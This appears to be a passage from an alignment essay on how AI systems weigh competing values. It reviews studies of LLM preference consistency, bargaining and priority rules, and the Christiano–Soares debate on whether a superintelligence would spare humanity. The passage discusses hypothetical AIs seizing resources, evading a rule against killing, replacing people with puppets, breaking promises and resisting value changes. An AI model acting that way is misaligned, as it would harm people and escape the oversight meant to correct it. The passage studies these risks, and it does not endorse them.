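A common objection to *Utility Engineering* was that its questions measure only what a model says when asked. Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this by also posing open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but these were still stated choices with no consequences.

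Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. Models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Other language models then compared pairs of entries without knowing which outcome went with which. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

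The models could have done better, because when the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and of performing well, their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time against entries written without that encouragement. The promised outcomes therefore seem not to have motivated the models, at least in this setting. One explanation is that training rewards good writing regardless of who benefits. A model trained that way might still consider its ranking when allocating funds, but nobody could infer this from its essays.

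A weighted sum needs a consistent ranking and also the sizes of gains and losses on a common scale. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models estimate such sizes consistently. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If a model estimates that someone would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and the tickets cost the same, it should also estimate that a $50 discount on the second would make the two equally attractive.

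The models' answers were often inconsistent by large amounts, even after the researchers averaged many responses, and no single utility function could reproduce them. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this isn't direct evidence about their own. But it shows they can fail to put comparisons on a common scale, even when that scale is dollars.

### Priorities that change with the question

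Small changes in wording can alter the answers too. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier study of moral dilemmas with four OpenAI models and four versions of the prompt for each dilemma. The original study asked "Should I pull the lever?", which can lead a model to give cautious advice or refuse to answer. With prompts that avoided this and other problems, all four models almost always gave the utilitarian answer to the trolley dilemma. A researcher who used only the original wording could have misread a difference in how models respond to requests for advice as a difference in their values.

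Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability. They translated their questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, relabelled the options, and inserted the questions into long software engineering tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated throughout. Part of this stability comes from averaging answers over both orders of the options. When models had no clear preference, they sometimes consistently chose "A" or consistently chose "B", whichever outcome it stood for. The researchers counted this as indifference, which made the utilities fit better. But an AI that has to act on a single answer can't average in this way.

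Rewording a question is also a mild test, because the subject stays the same. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined surveys that compare the values of language models with those of human cultures. It tested whether the results were stable, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicted agreement on others, and whether prompts could reliably make a model represent a culture, and it reported significant limitations in the surveys. If agreement on one issue doesn't reliably predict agreement on another, a model's answers about saving a child are weak evidence of what it would do with a distant galaxy.

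Models also prioritise values differently in specific conflicts than in response to general statements. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) scores ten models on ten basic human values, comparing their responses to general statements, such as those about equal opportunity, with how they resolve concrete conflicts between values. In the conflicts, the models gave less priority to broad concerns about the world and more to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand. An AI with these priorities would favour its users over a distant population.

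Part of a model's ranking can stay the same when the context changes. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), three models gave advice on everyday dilemmas. All three consistently ranked benevolence and connection last, below exploration and growth in every context. But security and stability counted for more in advice aimed at women, and growth became more prominent in advice about careers. A model could keep a fixed order among some values while weighting them differently from one conversation to the next, so the order alone wouldn't determine how much each value received.

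Training for consistency has had uneven results so far. *VALCON* (2026), a benchmark of whether models express the same values when roles change, reports that one training objective outperformed a simpler one on one of its accuracy scores by 19.4 percentage points in one model, but by only 0.3 and 3.4 points in two others.

### Systems designed to vote or bargain

Developers can also build a rule into an AI. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, compares agents that maximize expected value across several moral theories with agents whose theories vote. Maximizing expected value requires a common scale for the theories' rewards, but voting can fix each theory's influence without one. The designer supplies both the theories and the rule, so these agents can't show which rule an AI would acquire on its own.

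Bargaining is also used to train networks. Developers often train one network on several tasks at once. For each task they calculate a gradient, the direction of the small change to the network that would improve that task fastest. The gradients may point in different directions, and adding them up can leave the network worse at some tasks than if it had trained on each alone. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) treat the tasks as parties that negotiate over each change. They use the Nash solution to choose the change and report state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks.

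*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) defines a task's gain from a change as the rate at which the change improves the task. The agreed change is a sum of the tasks' gradients, each scaled by its own multiplier. If the gradients are at right angles, a task's multiplier is 1 divided by the length of its gradient. A task whose gradient is ten times as long as another's therefore gets no extra influence, whereas in a simple sum it would have ten times as much.

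The 2023 paper also allows unequal bargaining weights. Suppose a minor task has a weight of 0.01 and a major task has a weight of 0.99. Suppose also that their gradients are equally long and at right angles, and that each change to the network has a fixed size. A weighted sum of the gradients improves the minor task about 1 per cent as fast as a change devoted entirely to it would. The Nash solution improves it 10 per cent as fast, and still improves the major task 99.5 per cent as fast as possible. This is because the frontier is a quarter circle, so near the end that favours the major task, a large gain for the minor task takes very little from the major one.

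The bargaining formula applies only where some change would help every task. It therefore doesn't apply to dividing a fixed stock of stars if the only available change is to move the boundary between people's share and the rest. The two gradients then point in exactly opposite directions, and no change improves both. An AI that bargained over each adjustment in this way would leave the division wherever it started.

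*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) later applied the same idea inside networks that contain many specialized parts, or experts, using Nash bargaining to determine how to merge them. But using Nash's rule to determine how much a network learns about each task doesn't necessarily make the finished network follow that rule when it acts. It could still put all its effort into one task whenever the tasks conflicted.

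### Judging a fair compromise

An AI might also choose a rule because it thought the rule was fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether the sum or the Nash product better matches what people and language models consider a good compromise. They asked participants to imagine leading a grant-making body that serves groups with different needs. As in Nash's example of Bill and Jack, the proposal with the higher product may spread benefits more evenly than the one with the higher sum.

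A model that judged the more even proposal fairer might still ignore the product when its own values conflicted. It could believe that two groups of people both have a claim to fair treatment without believing that its desire for more computers has such a claim against its concern for people. Its judgment about fairness would be more relevant if it were deciding how to merge its motivations and regarded them as parties to a negotiation.

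### Priority orders and fixed constraints

Values can also be combined without adding or bargaining. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how each company wants its models to behave, also use priority orders and fixed constraints. Under a strict priority order, an AI first does as well as it can by its top value, and considers the next value only to choose between options that tie on the first. A constraint rules out certain options, and the AI pursues its other values with those that remain. The table applies both methods to a fixed stock of resources when the dominant term is linear.

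| Rule | People's share |
|---|---|
| Human term first, with no limit to what people can use | 100 per cent |
| Human term first, fully satisfied by a billionth of the stock | One billionth |
| Dominant term first | 0 |
| Constraint: people must get at least 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Constraint: never kill anyone | Enough to stay alive, at most |

It is worse for people if an AI ranks their welfare strictly second to another value than if it gives their welfare a weight of 0.01 and the other value 0.99 in a weighted sum. Under the weighted sum, people get any resource that is more than 99 times as useful for their welfare as for the other value, and an AI might spare Earth for that reason. Under the strict ranking, they get only what makes no difference to the other value.

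Under constraints, people's share depends on what the developers wrote down and what the AI learned from it. Like the reluctance to kill that Greenblatt considers, a rule against killing could save people but wouldn't give them any distant stars. The AI might also look for ways to get rid of people without breaking the rule.

A strict order also violates expected utility theory. Suppose an AI's first priority is that people survive, and it can either take half the stars safely or take all of them with some risk of killing everyone. It chooses the safe half even if the risk is one in a trillion trillion. No finite weight on survival produces this choice at every level of risk. An AI that followed the order literally might never pursue its other goals, because almost anything it did could slightly change people's chances of survival. Developers could tell it to ignore risks below some threshold,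 but then it would treat a risk just above the threshold completely differently from one just below.

Training may not produce rules this rigid. Zhou and Ackerman also told models that a winning entry would fund a harmful cause. Models sometimes refused to write anything, which looks like a constraint. When the researchers excluded the refusals, the remaining entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries for a competition that funded nothing, so the models that did the work did it worse. The aversion to harmful causes therefore acted as a prohibition in some cases and as one influence among several in others.

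### Large resources and reflective systems

No experiment has yet tested how a system that can reflect on and revise its values would divide large resources. The closest work on value revision is by Mazeika and colleagues, who asked models to rate futures in which some of their preferences had reversed. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their stronger preferences had reversed. An AI that rated futures this way might resist changes that erased its concern for people, but it might equally resist giving that concern more influence.

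The same researchers offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 immediately and various amounts up to five years later. Its answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. For example, an agent might divide the value of a reward by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. It would prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 in ten months. If both payments were 50 months further away, it would prefer the $1,500, but it would switch to the $1,000 as the dates approached. An AI like this could promise people a share of the stars and later want to break the promise when the handover was due. A system able to revise itself might remove the inconsistency first, but nobody knows which of the two preferences it would keep.

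Researchers could try a smaller version by letting a system examine its conflicting motives, adjust them, and then spend real money. Even a clear result would be hard to extrapolate to larger budgets. If an AI valued *x* dollars for some purpose at ln(1 + *x*/1,000,000), its value for $1,000 would differ from a straight line by only 0.05 per cent. Returns would look linear in an experiment with budgets of that size, although the same AI would have steeply diminishing returns once it controlled trillions.

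## What the human term would be spent on

The running example has treated resources for the human term as resources for people. Yudkowsky and Soares think this assumption is the weakest part of the hopeful case. An AI might have no human term, or one that isn't about the people who exist, or one that is about them but is too inexact for them to like the results. People arguing about whether a superintelligence would be slightly kind often mix up these possibilities, and Christiano and Soares had to separate them in a long online exchange in 2023.

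### The case for a trace of kindness

Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, for caring about what existing weak creatures want. He thinks people care a little about what actual cows want, and wouldn't see making improved cow-shaped objects as helping them. He also thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures happened to exist. He took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness. He found it striking to be so confident that AIs would have a million times less kindness than humans, the only smart minds anyone has observed.

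His main argument is that messy preferences give kindness many chances to appear. Suppose an AI has a trillion preferences, and each independently has a one in a trillion chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is about 63 per cent. If the preferences all came from a single source and were kind or unkind together, that chance would be one in a trillion. He adds that training would barely select against such a faint preference.

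Christiano described the amount of kindness in an AI as a share of resources, as a weight among its preferences, and as the fraction of its inner parties that were kind before they bargained. These amounts can differ enormously. An AI with messy values is more likely to have some term for humans among them. But if kindness makes up only a trillionth of those values, it would get a trillionth of the universe in a bargain between equals, and usually nothing if the AI maximizes a linear sum.

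Sceptics object that kindness is one arbitrary preference among a vast number of possible ones, so an AI is very unlikely to have it. Christiano answered that humans, the only smart minds we can examine, do have it. This would be weak evidence if people asked about kindness only because they happen to be kind. An argument that AIs will like art because humans do is weak for this reason, since we ask about art because we like it. But any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, even if the species itself wasn't. Our not knowing how to make an AI kind on purpose doesn't support the sceptics either, because humans evolved to be kind without anyone intending it.

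### Accidents that add up

Yudkowsky replied with a list of accidents in human history. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship explicitly, and used empathy to predict each other. Later they acquired religions and a belief in objective morality. *Human Values Are Contingent*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, develops this account. A primate can predict another primate by using its own brain as a model, and it ends up feeling some of what it models, so people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike body or brain, so it has to learn about human pain without using itself as a model. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders like us, but they think kindness is much more likely in aliens than in an AI trained to predict text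 and solve artificial problems.

Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten separate accidents each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds would probably have had some accidents that made them kinder too. This argument depends on whether each cause adds some kindness on its own or all of them have to be present. Suppose there are ten causes, and a new mind has an independent, even chance of having each. Its chance of having any kindness is 1,023 in 1,024 if each cause adds a little, but only 1 in 1,024 if kindness requires all ten.

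An AI's chances may not be independent. If most of the causes work only in a brain like ours, an AI could miss them all together. Christiano suggested some causes specific to AIs: developers train them to imitate people, who are known to be kind, and expect them to behave kindly. A reader of Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* argued that engineers could copy whatever makes human minds nice without repeating the history that produced it. Soares worries in the essay that a very different mind would fill in the details differently. Power corrupts humans, and some other kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way that nobody thought to guard against.

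Christiano found one argument for kindness being rare compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were still not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smart. But he thinks this continued training would remove kindness only if being kind was a disadvantage during training.

### Many ways to satisfy a weak creature

Soares mostly responded by discussing what the kindness would consist of. An AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" by granting people's wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. If it met a baby, it would have to decide whether the baby's preferences included growing up. Soares thinks an AI could work out which interpretation people would endorse after long reflection, but would have no particular reason to adopt it.

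He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy every fish's preferences, but not if he could instead spend the $5 on satisfying them in a way that led fish to develop and learn the meaning of friendship. More generally, he argued that even a tiny budget for a goal may not be spent on that goal if something similar but better is available. An AI might likewise spend its budget for satisfying human preferences on something similar that it considers better.

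Christiano replied that most people trying to help a creature would stop if the creature hated the help. He thinks some utilitarians might impose a change that the creatures considered as bad as murder, but that this is unusual. Respect for autonomy seems to him enough to avoid killing everyone, even without a theory of what people would want on reflection. Soares answered that the creatures might welcome each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as teenagers might if they could permanently commit themselves to their current philosophies. He did shift a little, saying there was plausibly at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep humans and warp them instead of killing them.

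Oliver Habryka expected the concept of kindness to change under reflection. He compared kindness to concern for the gods. People who stop believing in the gods don't feel that they have abandoned a value, and a superintelligence might similarly decide that "existing weak agents" was a confused category. It might then prefer some idealized being to the humans who are alive. Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans, after reflection, would choose to kill people who wanted to live.

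Another participant suggested that a modest form of kindness would be to leave people's surroundings alone and let them run indefinitely on a fixed allowance of computing power. This seems an easier target because it requires little knowledge of what people want. But *If Anyone Builds It* describes how it could go wrong. An AI scans everyone's brain, puts the copies in a simulation and leaves them alone, and the first few to master the simulation become its permanent dictators.

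### How exact the concern has to be

Even a nearly complete set of human values might not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a preference for novelty, so it repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, since engineers who could get that close could presumably fix the last mistake.

Wei Dai raised the same problem for AIs with several objectives. He thought that even if one objective was about humans, the AI might still have to care in "exactly the right way" to avoid a dystopia. Turner distinguished two interpretations of this claim. The first is that there must be no plan that scores well on the AI's values but is bad for people. He thinks this requirement is both hopeless and unnecessary. The second is that the outcome could depend on many details of how the AI's concern for people influences its decisions.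 He finds this plausible, and thinks those details may be very hard to get right.

*Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* gives Turner's reason for rejecting the first. He contrasts a child who wants to work hard with one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. The second child gains from any trick that fools her, while the child who wants to work hard would get less done if he fooled himself, so he avoids plans that might mislead him. On this view, a value guides the search for plans, and the search isn't aimed at finding flaws in the value. The value also needn't be perfect. A love of candy might consist of thousands of small habits, and a person who lost one of them would still love candy.

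This seems right about self-deception, but it doesn't help if the AI cares about the wrong thing. Turner notes that if those habits were all about flowers instead of candy, the person would pursue flowers. An AI devoted to something similar to human welfare, but not the same, would protect that aim just as carefully. The details of the aim would matter even more after a values handshake, since the AI would then maximize whatever its shards had specified.

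Dai asked how a shard with a distorted version of human values would be corrected before the AI's values became fixed. He also warned that new proposals can look safe because they are too vague for anyone to see how they fail. Turner called these great points, but still thought it substantially easier to align part of an AI's motivations perfectly than to align all of them. He also thought that having more interests bargaining meant a better chance that some were aligned. That helps if the interests do bargain, but much less under a linear sum.

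Carlsmith examines the more general claim that optimizing for slightly wrong values loses nearly everything of value. Yudkowsky has suggested that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to change it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is called "extremal Goodhart". A right measure and a slightly wrong one may give similar scores to ordinary outcomes, but an AI that optimizes hard will search far beyond these. If the two measures are unrelated among those more extreme outcomes, the outcome that scores best on the wrong measure will, on average, score no better than a random one on the right measure.

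Suppose scores on the right and wrong measures of value follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. An AI that picks the best of a huge number of outcomes by the wrong measure then gets, on average, about 90 per cent of the improvement it could have got by using the right one. Searching harder doesn't change this proportion, so value collapses only if the correlation breaks down at the extremes. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who argues for such a collapse has to say much more about when and why the correlation would break down.

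He also points out that if small differences in values ruin everything, most people with unlimited power would be as dangerous to each other as an AI that wanted paperclips. Some of his friends would be happy with a future that repeated one perfect experience, which Yudkowsky considers almost worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering, agree about a great deal in daily life. With unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith thinks that many people with such power would still create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, values can be somewhat wrong without ruining the future, though people resemble each other in ways that an AI may not resemble them.

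### Cheap substitutes

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that people are safe if an AI enjoys having them around more than it would enjoy any puppets it could build from the same matter. Suppose an AI's human term measures cheerful humanlike behaviour instead of welfare. Suppose also that a unit of resources produces 1 unit of this behaviour if the AI spends it on real people and 200 if it builds simple puppets.

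Under a linear sum, puppets pass the 99-to-1 test that real people fail, because 0.01 × 200 is 2, which is more than the dominant term's 0.99. The superintelligence therefore allocates the whole universe to the human term, but spends it all on puppets rather than people. Under the Nash rule, it allocates the usual 1 per cent to the human term and spends all of that on puppets.

Substitutes also threaten the arrangements that saved Earth. In the weighted sum, Earth survived because leaving it alone was worth 500 units of human welfare, which added 5 to the total. If a simulation made from a thousandth of Earth's materials also scored 500 units, the AI could build it and use the rest of the planet for its other goals, for a total of about 5.99. Under bargaining, people gave up their stars in return for Earth. If the human term gave the simulation the same score as Earth, there would be no reason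 to make that trade.

An AI might also keep real people but alter them to suit its other goals, and here the rules do give different results. Suppose people already have 1 per cent of the stock, and altering them would make their lives 2 per cent worse while slightly increasing the dominant term. An AI that maximizes the weighted sum would alter them if the dominant term gained more than about two millionths of its full range. Under the Nash rule, the gain would have to be a hundred times larger, about two ten-thousandths, because the product gives more weight to losses by a party that has little.

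A bargain would give resources to an AI's unpleasant values as well as its kind ones. Dai asked why an AI whose values were one-trillionth kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part that enjoyed its enemies' suffering or having power over others. Christiano thinks training gives AIs far less reason to be spiteful than evolution gave humans. Dai answered that spite could come from training AIs to compete with each other, or from a clumsy attempt to teach them justice.

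### What a 1 per cent share would be worth

Let *q* be the fraction of the human term's resources that does good by human standards, after subtracting any harm. If value is linear in resources, a share *h* is worth *h* × *q* of the maximum, so a 1 per cent share is worth *q* per cent.

| *q* | Value of a 1 per cent share, out of the maximum | Equivalent in well-used stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
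| 0.5 | 0.5 per cent | 10¹⁹ |
| 0.01 | 0.01 per cent | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.0000001 | One billionth | 2 × 10¹² |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 per cent | Worse than none |

Greenblatt estimates that sparing humanity takes less than a billionth of the resources. If that is right, even the share in the fourth row would be enough for survival, as long as the well-used part went to people now alive.

This treats *q* as a known proportion, which makes survival look easy. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that the human term is exactly right and a 90 per cent chance that it is about something else. The average value is 0.1 per cent of the maximum, the same as if a tenth of the term's resources were certain to be well used, but people would have nothing nine times out of ten instead of being sure of 2 × 10¹⁸ stars. The errors that Soares describes are mostly all-or-nothing, since a mistake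 about what the term refers to affects everything the AI spends on it. More bargaining power would then make a good outcome larger but no more likely, and if *q* is negative, it would make things worse.

### Ruthless or mildly kind

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that *q* would be very low by default for an artificial superintelligence (ASI). According to the essay, the only two ways an AI can achieve impressive things in practice are by imitating skilled humans and by searching for actions that bring about the results it wants. Searching tends to turn mild aims into ruthless ones. Even if its human term had a large weight, an AI that thinks it good for someone to be happy might do them no good, because it might drug them by force to make their happiness as probable as possible.

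Imitation doesn't have this problem, because most of the people an AI imitates aren't ruthless. The essay says today's language models get almost all their abilities this way, but doubts that imitation can lead to superintelligence. If millions of models were sealed in a box for thousands of years to develop new sciences, they would need some way to decide which of their ideas to keep, and the essay argues that this has to depend on results. As they learned more, what they had absorbed from humans would become a shrinking share of what they knew.

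A commenter replied that developers could keep training the models' character throughout. Suppose the original human-derived training counts as 100 units and each century in the box adds another 100. If all the new training is about results, the human-derived share falls to 1 per cent after 99 centuries. If 5 per cent of the new training is about character, the share that favours kindness, old and new combined, levels off near 5 per cent. These are shares of training, not resources, and nobody knows how one would translate into the other. The commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that AIs trained like this would be nice, and was a little less confident about superintelligence.

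Another commenter noted that reinforcement learning is a growing part of language model training, and that the models might come to pursue goals while keeping the humanlike values they started with. If those values included the ordinary habit of asking people whether they want help, *q* could be high even if the weight on those values was small.

Competition among AIs could still eliminate a small concern for people. One contributor to a later discussion of the Christiano and Soares exchange expects AIs to build successors, which would build their own, and those best at seizing resources to spread fastest. Another answered that a patient AI could secure its power first and act on its concern for people afterwards, so the concern would use almost none of its resources in the meantime. The exception is a race so intense that the AIs' industry boils the oceans. People would then need huge shelters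 during the race, and an AI that gave them only a billionth of its concern might not be able to spare the resources to build the shelters.
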